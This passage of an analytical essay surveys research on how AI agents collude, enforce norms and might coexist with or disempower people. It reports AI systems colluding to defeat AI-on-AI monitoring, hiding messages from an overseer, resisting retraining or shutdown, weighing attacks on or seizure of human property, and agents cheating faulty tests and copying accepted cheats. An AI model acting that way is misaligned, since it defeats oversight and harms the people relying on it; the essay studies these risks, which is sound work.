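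High prices alone do not prove collusion. Hammond and colleagues report that pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in German markets with two petrol stations, which they read as strong evidence of collusion. But the high prices could be a habit rather than an enforced norm. To tell the difference, researchers have to make one seller cut its price and see how the other responds.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied collusion among pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation. It updates one entry after every round and occasionally tries a random price. The programs could not communicate, started with no knowledge of the market and were not told to collude.

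The economists measured the result by the profit gain Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>)/(π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>), where π is the sellers' average profit, π<sub>N</sub> is the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> is the profit of a monopoly. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. With two sellers, it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings they tried.

They then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival responded by cutting its own price, for instance by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.55. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original price cut unprofitable.

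Two further tests support the explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish, priced almost competitively. Impatient programs did too. At δ = 0.35 the profit gain fell to 0.16, and in this market permanent retaliation can sustain collusion only if δ is above about 0.4. The programs never learned permanent retaliation, because they experimented so often that one of them would soon have cut its price by accident and trapped both in a price war.

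These programs were slow, needing 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but remained substantial with three or four. Language models start with much more knowledge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues studied whether such models reach high prices without being told to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model sellers raised prices together. When a large model faced a small one, the large one set a high price and the small one followed. In its written reasoning, one seller gave avoiding a price war as a reason for its price, so the prospect of punishment can apparently keep prices high before any punishment occurs.

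The same experiments provide the best counter-evidence. A simple instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, brought prices down almost to cost, below the level that ordinary competition would have produced. This would not have worked on a Q-learning program, which cannot follow written instructions. However, sellers write the instructions and profit from high prices, so a law would have to give them a reason to include this one.

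Collusion among AI agents would be far more dangerous if it covered the supervision of AI than if it only raised petrol prices. Several proposed safety methods use one AI system to check another, and they fail if the two collude. A group of agents could enforce such collusion by refusing to deal with any agent that reported another. The collusion might also be hard to notice. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and today's models are much stronger.

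Agents could also exclude people without planning to. Hammond and colleagues expect that AI systems may prefer to deal with other AI systems because these answer faster, cost less and are always available. If such agents also punish slow or unpredictable partners, they will mostly punish human businesses. The harm would be severe only if people depended on those agents for necessities and had no other supplier.

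### Threats that nobody can call off

A fine deters agents only if they expect the enforcer to impose it even when doing so hurts the enforcer. An enforcer therefore gains from *commitment*, which means binding itself so that it can't back out or would lose a lot by doing so. Software is well suited to commitment because its owner can set it to act on complicated conditions and then give up the power to stop it.

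The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* explains the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve and lose 1 or crash and lose 10. Each driver therefore wants to throw away the wheel first, which researchers call a *commitment race*, and if both do it at the same moment they crash.

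Two enforcement systems could repeatedly trigger each other's penalties. Suppose two marketplaces each hold deposits from the other's members, and each automatically seizes a deposit whenever the other does. A single mistaken seizure would start a chain of seizures that ended only when the deposits ran out.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. It was meant to deter attacks, and it made the threat of retaliation more believable. But Hammond and colleagues describe its response as automatic and largely irrevocable, so there would have been little chance to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. Leaving a person in charge may not help much. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people aboard, after the system's operators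 had one minute to override it and chose to trust it.

The ability to make credible commitments also helps extortionists. A victim of ransomware, software that locks up data until the owner pays, has little reason to pay unless the attacker is likely to restore the data. An agent that could prove it would keep its word would collect more ransoms. An enforcement service that carried out contracts regardless of their content would give any extortionist that proof.

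This could lead to disaster only if the commitments controlled weapons or systems such as power grids, and people could not cancel them in time. Competition pushes towards commitments that people cannot cancel, because some threats are believable only if no human can intervene.

Yet the power to commit can also prevent wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory and agree on each side's chance of winning it. Suppose the territory is worth 100, one side has a 60% chance of winning, and war reduces each side's payoff by 20. Fighting is worth an average of 40 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker. Letting a simulation with the same odds decide is worth 60 and 40. Both sides prefer the simulation, but only if each can trust the other to accept the result. Legal systems already favour the useful kind of commitment to some extent. They enforce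 contracts, which has made large gains from trade possible, but they won't normally make a blackmailer's threat more credible by promising to lock him up if he fails to carry it out. An institution that enforces commitments among AI agents would also need to refuse harmful ones, and somebody would have to decide which those are.

### Whoever runs the enforcement

Suppose agents share a register of contract-breakers, and being listed costs an agent 100 units in lost business. The agent that keeps the register can demand up to 99 units from an honest agent to leave its name off, and the honest agent will pay. The keeper can also list its owner's competitors. The other agents will help without meaning to, because they punish whoever is listed.

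The moralists make this worse, because an agent that keeps trading with a wrongly listed partner is itself breaking the rule and risks being listed. Hadfield considers a shared standard essential to effective punishment, but that same standard makes it worthwhile to take control of its source. One experiment already had a dishonest enforcer, though agents in an experiment have little at stake.

A company executive or a head of government could capture the enforcement, even if all the agents work exactly as their makers intended. Even an honest enforcer might be biased. Hammond and colleagues point to research suggesting that some AI systems favour other AI systems, and an AI judge with that bias would tend to rule against people in disputes with AI systems. Darius and colleagues list "implicit social scoring" in the welfare system among the risks of interacting agents.

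People have long dealt with corrupt police and judges, and AI enforcers should be easier to supervise in some respects. An inspector can run a copy of an AI judge on a thousand test cases to see whether it favours one side, which nobody can do with a human judge. Cryptography may eventually let outsiders check which program made a decision without seeing private data. If there are several registers, agents can ignore a corrupt one. Capture becomes catastrophic mainly when these checks are absent: a single enforcer controls access to things everyone needs, its victims can't appeal or leave, and it can use force against anyone who tries to replace it.

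### Selection for what spreads

Rules and agents also change over time, and competition may decide which ones survive. Hammond and colleagues compare an AI model's training to the development of a single organism. Developers, customers and regulators then act like natural selection by copying some models and dropping others. This process can be much faster than biological evolution because people can copy or rewrite software almost at will.

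Enforcement institutions would also be subject to competition, which could displace human judges even if nobody dislikes them. In an invented example, two marketplaces start with equal trade. One lets people appeal to a human judge, which slows its business, and its trade grows by 1% a month. The other settles every dispute by machine in a second, and its trade grows by 3% a month. The faster marketplace has 76% of the combined trade after five years and 91% after ten.

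This makes Fowler's result less reassuring. Agents that can choose which institutions to join will avoid rules that are bad for agents, but their choices don't protect people who are affected by the rules and have no say in which market the agents use.

Competition may also select for harmful traits in the agents. Vengefulness, deception and spite towards outsiders plausibly helped some of our ancestors, and training that rewards an agent for beating others could favour the same traits. A group needs members willing to punish cheats, but Hammond and colleagues consider vengefulness a crude way to motivate them and prefer punishments no larger than deterrence requires.

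Selection can also preserve cooperation. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language models played a repeated game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Cooperation among GPT-4 models started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini models often cooperated less than 60% of the time. The models are old, but the differences between them suggest that developers have considerable influence on the outcome.

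As long as people choose which agents to buy and can tell which ones serve them well, competition should generally favour agents that are useful to people. Enforcement can help by fining agents that profit at others' expense, which makes doing so less profitable. The danger is greatest if automated firms choose the agents, as in Critch's production web, and their profits no longer depend much on human customers.

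### Goals of the group, and lock-in

Hammond and colleagues say that a group has a goal if assuming so helps to predict what it does. By this test, a termite colony has the goal of building a mound, even though no single termite could build one. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that each remove unwanted posts or increase engagement. Together the programs might steer users' political views in one direction, although none has any political aim.

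Enforcement could create such goals because it makes members depend on one another. Suppose each agent in a supply chain pays a penalty for late delivery. If a human ordered one agent to shut down, its partners would be late, so they would start a replacement or move its work elsewhere. The chain would resist being switched off, even though each agent was only trying to avoid a penalty. Hammond and colleagues likewise suggest that self-preservation could become useful to a group whose agents rely on one another. They call the subject speculative, and it is the only risk factor for which they offer no case study.

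Harmful enforcement among AI agents would be worst if it led to *lock-in*, a state of affairs that has become very hard to change, whether or not anyone still wants it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a human would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

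Human institutions change partly because their members die, reinterpret the founders' wishes or rebel. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an AI institution could avoid each of these. It could store its goals in many places, with digital error correction, so that no copying mistake survives. When a new situation arose, it could start a fresh copy of an original AI system and ask what the founding values require. If individual systems drifted at random, a majority vote would cancel most of the errors. With three systems that each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. (The vote gives no protection if all three share the same mistake, which is likely for copies of one model.)

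Such an institution would also have to defeat outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested economic and military power, as it might if most major powers agreed to set it up. It could then run far more loyal AI systems than its opponents have people or machines, and watch its opponents closely enough to stop them from building rival weapons. Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, without predicting that anyone will do it. Their claim also depends on reliable methods for giving AI systems a chosen goal, which don't exist yet.

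This argument doesn't apply well to emergent goals. Digital error correction preserves written goals, but a goal that arises by accident from many contracts isn't written down. An enforcement institution could still preserve the contracts. If it punished every attempt to change them, the behaviour they produce would also continue, even if no person or agent had ever chosen it.

Lock-in could also protect things worth keeping. Finnveden and colleagues give the examples of a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a guarantee of democratic decisions, and note that liberal democracy might need some kind of stability to survive in the long run. But a good rule that is very hard to change can still become a bad one when circumstances change.

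### What weak enforcement costs

Agents that can appear and vanish under any name give others little reason to trust them. If a buyer values some data at 100 units but expects one seller in five to take the money and deliver nothing, it will pay at most 80. An honest seller whose costs are 85 stays out of the market, and both lose a deal that would have created 15 units of value. As honest sellers leave, the share of cheats rises and the price falls further. A register that kept out the cheats would restore the trade.

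Weak commitments can also lead to deaths. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise not to use it.

In experiments with people, punishment can increase cooperation and still leave groups worse off. National Geographic's *Winners don’t punish* discusses a study of public goods games in 16 cities. Players cooperated more when they could punish one another, but in 13 of the 16 groups they earned less on average, because punishing used up some of the money that cooperation produced. These games probably understate the value of real enforcement, because they leave out most of the fraud and violence it prevents.

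Some forms of enforcement help honest agents more than extortionists. Hammond and colleagues favour unique identifiers for agents, which would let reputations form without giving anyone the power to make irrevocable threats. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would lose something each time it carried one out, and everyone would know whom to punish.

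## Would AI agents' law protect people?

AI agents that punish cheating among themselves might also punish agents that cheat or rob people. If they did, people could live safely alongside AIs far more capable than they are, including AIs that don't care about human welfare. Since 2009, economists, lawyers and AI researchers have debated how likely this is.

### Hanson's argument from law

After a 2009 workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values, Robin Hanson objected that good law matters more. He compared the arrival of capable robots with emigration. People who have to choose a new country look for demand for their skills, cheap goods and authorities who keep robbers in check, rather than studying surveys of the inhabitants' opinions. People choosing a country to retire in worry less about demand for their skills, but still need the locals to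 respect property.

Hanson would want AIs to be competent, law-abiding business partners while they are about as capable as people. Later, when people have little left to sell, people would live on what they own, as in his scenario of copied minds. If AIs settle their own disputes under the same law that protects human property, he expects people to have a long and comfortable retirement, whatever the AIs want for themselves.

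This argument depends on people and AIs sharing the same law. AIs could repeal a law that served only people and lose nothing, but they would be reluctant to damage a law they need for their own dealings. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson applies this to contracts. Older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to stay loyal to the old generation's aims. Their successors would hesitate to break these contracts in case other contracts failed too. Hanson finds this far more workable than the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of an AI with provably benign values whose successors provably share them, though he accepts that it might not work in every scenario.

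### Why strong agents might keep to the law

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, at first thought law would protect people only from AIs no cleverer than themselves. A powerful AI seems to gain from robbing a person if the property is worth more than the resources needed to take it plus anything useful the person would have produced with it. Grace came to think this reasoning wrongly generalises from a case with one AI and one person. In a large population, law amounts to a promise by nearly everyone to side with whoever is under attack, so a robber has to face nearly everyone else.

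Breaking that promise is safe only if most of the powerful agents break it at the same time. Recruiting them is dangerous because any of them might report the plot, and a bigger plot is easier to discover. Succeeding is also dangerous, because robbing one minority shows that it can be done, and some members of the majority may belong to the next minority. These obstacles don't depend on human psychology, so they could apply to AI agents too.

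Grace has doubts because other things might also be holding people back. Compassion and conformity probably help, and AIs may have less of both. She suggests looking at groups that attract little sympathy, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression is that law still protects them somewhat, although majorities often steal from them under a legal pretext. She had not examined the evidence closely. The distribution of power also matters, because an AI stronger than all others combined needs no accomplices, and three AIs that together hold most of the power can conspire much more easily than millions can.

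She also thinks rules have a practical advantage, because compliance with them is easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers proper breaks, but can hardly tell whether its policy best balances everyone's interests. People would have the same difficulty checking the values of an AI smarter than they are.

### What a seizure would risk

A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, shows how much the fear of unravelling has to achieve. Let people own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs the rest. If the AIs seize the human share, there is a probability *p* that the property system collapses and they lose everything. Seizure pays if

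(1 − *p*) > (1 − *h*), or simply *p* < *h*.

If people own 1% of all property, AIs gain by taking it unless doing so has more than a 1% chance of wrecking the system they rely on for the other 99%. If people own only 0.01%, any risk above one in 10,000 is enough to deter the AIs. In this one respect, people become safer as their share shrinks. If people own 40%, the risk would have to exceed 40%, although people would then probably have enough power to defend themselves.

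The threshold depends on how much wealth the collapse and the seizure would each destroy. If a collapse would destroy only half of all wealth, the risk has to exceed 2% to protect a 1% share. If the seizure itself uses up half of what it takes, a risk of 0.5% is enough. The risk of collapse is less of a deterrent to a small group of AIs. A group that owns 9% of all wealth and takes the human 1% for itself gains on average unless the risk is above 10%, though the other AIs could more easily defeat such a small group.

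The main dispute is about *p*. It could be close to zero if AIs can agree that the law protects only AIs, and can trust one another not to go on to rob AIs after robbing people.

### Can AIs leave people out?

Grace considers an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs dangerous. Each AI could then guess, without any risky plotting, which side the others would take, and robbing people would look like a special case rather than a precedent for robbing AIs. She would prefer a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, which would blur the line. She thinks giving humans and AIs separate legal systems from the start would be a terrible idea.

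Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher formerly at Epoch AI, doubts that the main division would be between AIs and people. He sees AI risk mainly as a problem of poor institutions. AIs will have different goals, just as people do, so he expects conflicts with AIs and people on both sides. Some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans can, but he thinks people will hand over control while that advantage is still modest.

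AIs also become outdated as newer models outclass them. Barnett argues that each AI therefore has a reason to oppose any general practice of robbing the less capable. He compares this with a plan to confiscate the wealth of everyone over 90, which younger people would resist because they hope to reach that age. This norm would not stop a lone thief, which he leaves to ordinary law. He adds that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and keep agreements, and that a group with little power is hardly worth attacking. His example is that modern people have no reason to fight hunter-gatherers. That example is less comforting than he intends, since farmers and settlers took much of the land that hunter-gatherers once used.

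Barnett's critics think the line between AIs and people is easy to draw. AIs in one company may descend from a single training run, share goals as a result, and find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. One critic estimated a 10–20% chance that, before people become obsolete, AIs will be seriously misaligned, scheme to achieve long-term goals and present a roughly united front, at least within one company. Barnett estimated about 3% on a strict reading of those conditions and 20% on a looser one, so some of the disagreement is about definitions.

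Another critic says that perhaps 1% of people don't care about norms for their own sake. The rest think the rules are right and will punish a breach even when doing so harms them, which makes it fairly easy to find honest police and judges. If almost every agent in a society obeyed the rules only when it benefited from doing so, the enforcers would need watching too. And if robbing people made every AI richer, no AI would have a selfish reason to object. Barnett replies that humans learned to respect property and contracts because doing so worked, and that rational AIs with similar problems would probably learn the same.

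Barnett's argument from ageing is weaker than his argument from mixed interests, because an AI that fears its own obsolescence can support a rule against robbing old AIs, and that rule need not cover people. But an AI whose customers, partners or shareholders are human loses money when somebody robs them, so protecting AIs without also protecting people becomes harder as the two economies become more entangled.

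### Trade instead of war

Under current law, people can own AIs, but AIs can't own anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this arrangement pushes people and AIs towards war. They consider AIs that can plan, have goals partly different from people's, and are powerful enough to have some chance of defeating humanity, but would take a serious risk by trying.

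The owner of such an AI has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, since a replacement that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. Either would stop the AI from achieving its current goals, so it has reason to resist. The state would side with the owner, so the AI would expect to face far more opponents than the company alone.

In the model, humans and the AI can each attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting the AI down or changing its goals, and an AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

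| | People attack | People ignore AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side attacks, attacking earns 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side does nothing, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each side therefore attacks, whatever it expects the other to do, and they end with 2,000 between them when they could have had 6,000. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, but that order assumes that striking first brings a large advantage.

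Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also test a right not to be deleted. With that right, people exploit the AI and get 3,500, while the AI gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide with the AI. That is too little, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The right itself also only makes people worse off, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it.

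Salib and Goldstein propose three other rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. A contract solves a small version of the same problem. Without courts, a sale has the same payoffs as the repeated game in the previous section (5 for cheating, 3 each for honesty, 1 each for no deal), so a buyer and a seller who meet only once don't trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, the reward for cheating falls to 2 and honesty becomes the better choice. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, as long as it may keep what it earns and can sue anyone who harms it.

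AIs and people could not rely on a contract to keep the peace, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, which can continue indefinitely. An attack would end this trade for good, and 1,667 trades at 3 each earn 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

That sum values a distant trade as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades required, but this is true only for very patient players. Endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is again the players' patience or the chance of another round, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, they can tolerate roughly a 20% chance each year that the relationship will end, but only a 0.06% chance if they trade once a year. Larger gains from each trade would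 lower the δ required.

Even when trade is worth more than war, trust matters, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, each will keep it only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If peace is worth 5,100, that chance must be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs the rights before they become dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be good evidence of their intentions.

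Research on people gives the theory some support. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side had something to offer the other, and this is the theory's most doubtful assumption when applied to people and advanced AI.

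### Would the trade last?

Salib and Goldstein answer that doubt with *comparative advantage*, the principle that trade depends on what each party gives up to do a job. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying $300 to an accountant who takes an hour, because she can earn $500 in the time she saves. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers and use all its chips for work it valued more. This could continue however clever the AI became.

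It fails if the AI is short of something that people also need, such as energy. The AI would then do better to take the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might solve its energy shortage, for instance with fusion, and be short of chips instead. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan adds that wages might fall below what a person needs to live, and that explaining a job to a human might take more effort than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen.

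A predictable end to trade would be dangerous long before it arrived. If both sides know that war will start on a certain date, each wants to strike shortly before the other. Each then has reason to strike earlier still, until both have reason to strike today. Salib told Filan that this is moderately worrying and that AI rights are not a simple fix for AI risk. The theory works only if both sides think profitable trade might continue indefinitely.

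Trade would also make AIs richer, and they could buy weapons. Salib and Goldstein respond that moderately powerful AIs without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst postpone the war. The delay would harm people if it gave an AI time to become overwhelmingly strong. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves and a general right to privacy. They suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. This is the same sort of threat as the Soviet Dead Hand, and a false alarm could likewise set it off. Their argument that rights can at worst postpone war holds only if war is otherwise almost certain. If developers could control these AIs by other means, granting rights would unnecessarily give up some of that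 control.

The model has only two players, so it doesn't cover wars among AIs, which could ruin people even if no one attacked them. Salib and Goldstein think the first human-level AI might act as one player if its copies share goals and can coordinate. Filan points to the regional proxy wars of the Cold War and notes that big wars are more likely when neither side knows who would win. Salib argues that rivals fight despite the gains from trade when a leader benefits personally from war or when they want something that can't be divided, such as global dominance. Denying AIs privacy would help people judge the AIs' strength, but it would help rival AIs less in judging one another.

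Finally, rights are useless if nobody enforces them. People might repeal AIs' rights once they became inconvenient. Salib and Goldstein answer that law coordinates millions of officials and changes slowly, and that few governments tax foreign companies to ruin even though those companies cannot vote. They say less about AIs that stop obeying human courts, beyond hoping that AIs will keep gaining more from trade than from disobedience. If agents ran their own enforcement institutions, a contract would protect a person only as far as those institutions enforced it, so Hanson's condition that AIs and people share the same law matters here too.

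### Losing influence without a crime

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any robbery or war. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. About 60% of US output has gone to workers' pay for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a strong reason to take account of them, but that reason would be much weaker if it depended on taxes from AI profits instead.

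Competition would then remove people step by step, as in Critch's production web. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for AIs. Workers stop learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes the machines more necessary. Losses in one area also weaken people in others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

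Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards zero. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a retired person might have a fixed income of $50,000 a year and spend $10,000 of it on necessities. If the price of those necessities rose by 20% a year, they would cost about $51,600 after nine years, more than the person's entire income, even though nobody had stolen anything or broken a contract.

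The relative version is close to what Hanson hopes for, a comfortable place away from the centre of events. Kulveit and colleagues consider even that an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. This part of the disagreement is about what makes a future good, so more evidence would not settle it. The absolute version contradicts Hanson's prediction, but whether it comes true for a given person depends on what they own. Someone who owns land or shares in AI companies gains from the same boom that ruins someone living on a fixed pension.

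AIs could also change the law by legal means. A reader commenting under *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, with compensation for existing people but not for later generations. The reader adds that high inflation could wipe out people's savings. Respect for property and contracts would do little to protect people from either policy.

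Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts like this one every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. But people react to what they expect. Customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money, and people who fear losing their influence may organise while they still have some. Kulveit and colleagues do consider this possibility, but argue that the companies' growing wealth would also shape politics and opinion. Jedlička argues well that people would resist, but less convincingly that they would win, and expects the conflict itself to be highly disruptive.

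An economic objection is that human work might keep its value. Salib and Goldstein note that farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. If AI makes most goods cheap, a growing share of spending could go to the slow work that still needs people. How much spending shifts depends on how readily buyers accept a machine's version of that work.

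### When shared law would hold

| Shared law is more likely to protect people if | It is more likely to fail if |
| --- | --- |
| Many AIs with different goals hold power | One AI, or a few that can conspire, hold most of it |
| AIs depend on the same courts and contracts for their own dealings | People's claims fall under a separate system |
| People and AIs own businesses together | AIs can take human property without hurting any AI |
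| Both sides expect trade to continue | Both can foresee when people will have nothing to offer |
| People own land or shares, and can block hostile laws | People live on fixed incomes under laws that AIs write |

The last row is the only protection against gradual disempowerment, since the others could all hold while people lost their influence legally.

Some of these conditions also conflict. Shared institutions work best if AIs and people have the same legal standing, but AIs with full standing could copy themselves by the billion and vote. Salib and Goldstein would avoid part of that danger by denying AIs the right to reproduce, and they take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. But each special restriction makes the law distinguish between AIs and people again, which gives AIs the kind of clear dividing line that Grace warned about.

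## What rules do today's agents make for themselves?

Hanson's hope that people could shelter under the AIs' law assumes that AI agents will make laws and keep them. Researchers have tested this in artificial societies since 2023, when a Stanford group built Smallville, a simulated town of language-model agents that talked, formed relationships and reflected on their memories. In 2024 the company Altera ran Project Sid, which put large populations of agents into the video game Minecraft. Those agents took on specialised jobs, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including a religion. But *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes both societies as having only soft norms, so nothing the agents agreed on was binding.

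In GovSim (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, agents had more to lose because they shared a *common-pool resource*, a stock such as a fishery that collapses if its users together take too much. The resource collapsed in 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario. The models are old now, and the agents could not write a law that would restrain them all.

### Conventions without a lawgiver

The easiest rule to establish is one that nobody gains by breaking, such as which side of the road to drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models settle on such a rule without anyone proposing it. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each names a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.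 Each agent remembers only its last five games and isn't told that a wider group exists.

Most early games fail, since two random picks from ten letters match only one time in ten. An agent nearly always repeats its letter after a success and tends to switch to its partner's after a failure. A letter that happens to spread early therefore produces more matches and spreads further. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 agents agreed on a letter about as quickly.

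The groups favoured some letters even when single agents did not. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory showed no clear preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials. The group's preference came from how agents handled failure. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and M's lead grew with further games.

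Ashery and colleagues then planted agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. Experiments with people suggest it takes about a quarter of the group. Among language models, the figure ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter with no planted agents.

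Later studies tested whether group size matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify a bias that agents have individually, create a new one or override their individual preferences. Above a critical size, chance has little effect on which outcome a group reaches. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500 agents.

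These shared letters are conventions rather than norms. The 50-point loss is built into the game, and agents neither disapprove of a partner that picks another letter nor give up points to punish it. The experiments also tested models from 2024 or earlier, on choices with no moral content.

Some agents may gain more influence than others without anyone appointing them. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 farmers for 30 rounds, with two clans of six and six agents without family. The agents discussed how to divide the work, without votes or enforcement. A stable ranking appeared, led by the agents that made the most proposals. This is partly built into the measure, because the study defines authority by how often others adopt an agent's proposals, so an agent that proposes nothing scores zero. A clearer result is that few proposals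 crossed between the clans, only 6.9% when all agents had similar skills.

### How a written rule gives way

Agents can also converge on breaking a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty automatic test that correct work would fail. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Passing the test therefore required cheating, so an honest agent could only fail it or report it.

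When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

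The record acts much like the shared source of rulings in Hadfield's theory. Every agent had the written rule in its instructions, but an automatic check had wrongly approved a breach, and most agents followed the check instead of the rule. To test this explanation, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only the record's description of it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the approval and penalised the cheat.

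Most agents still copied behaviour that was condemned in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that a teammate's cheat shows how to pass, which no honest submission can do. The agents may have learned a method as much as a sense of what the group allows. If so, removing rejected work from the record might help more than labelling it, though Vaid did not test this.

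Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams of six with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because only the first cheater was planted and neighbours may cheat for a shared reason. For example, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. On a second problem, all 3,055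 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

These results also depend on the model, and most come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this ranking of models may not hold elsewhere.

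### A constitution without police

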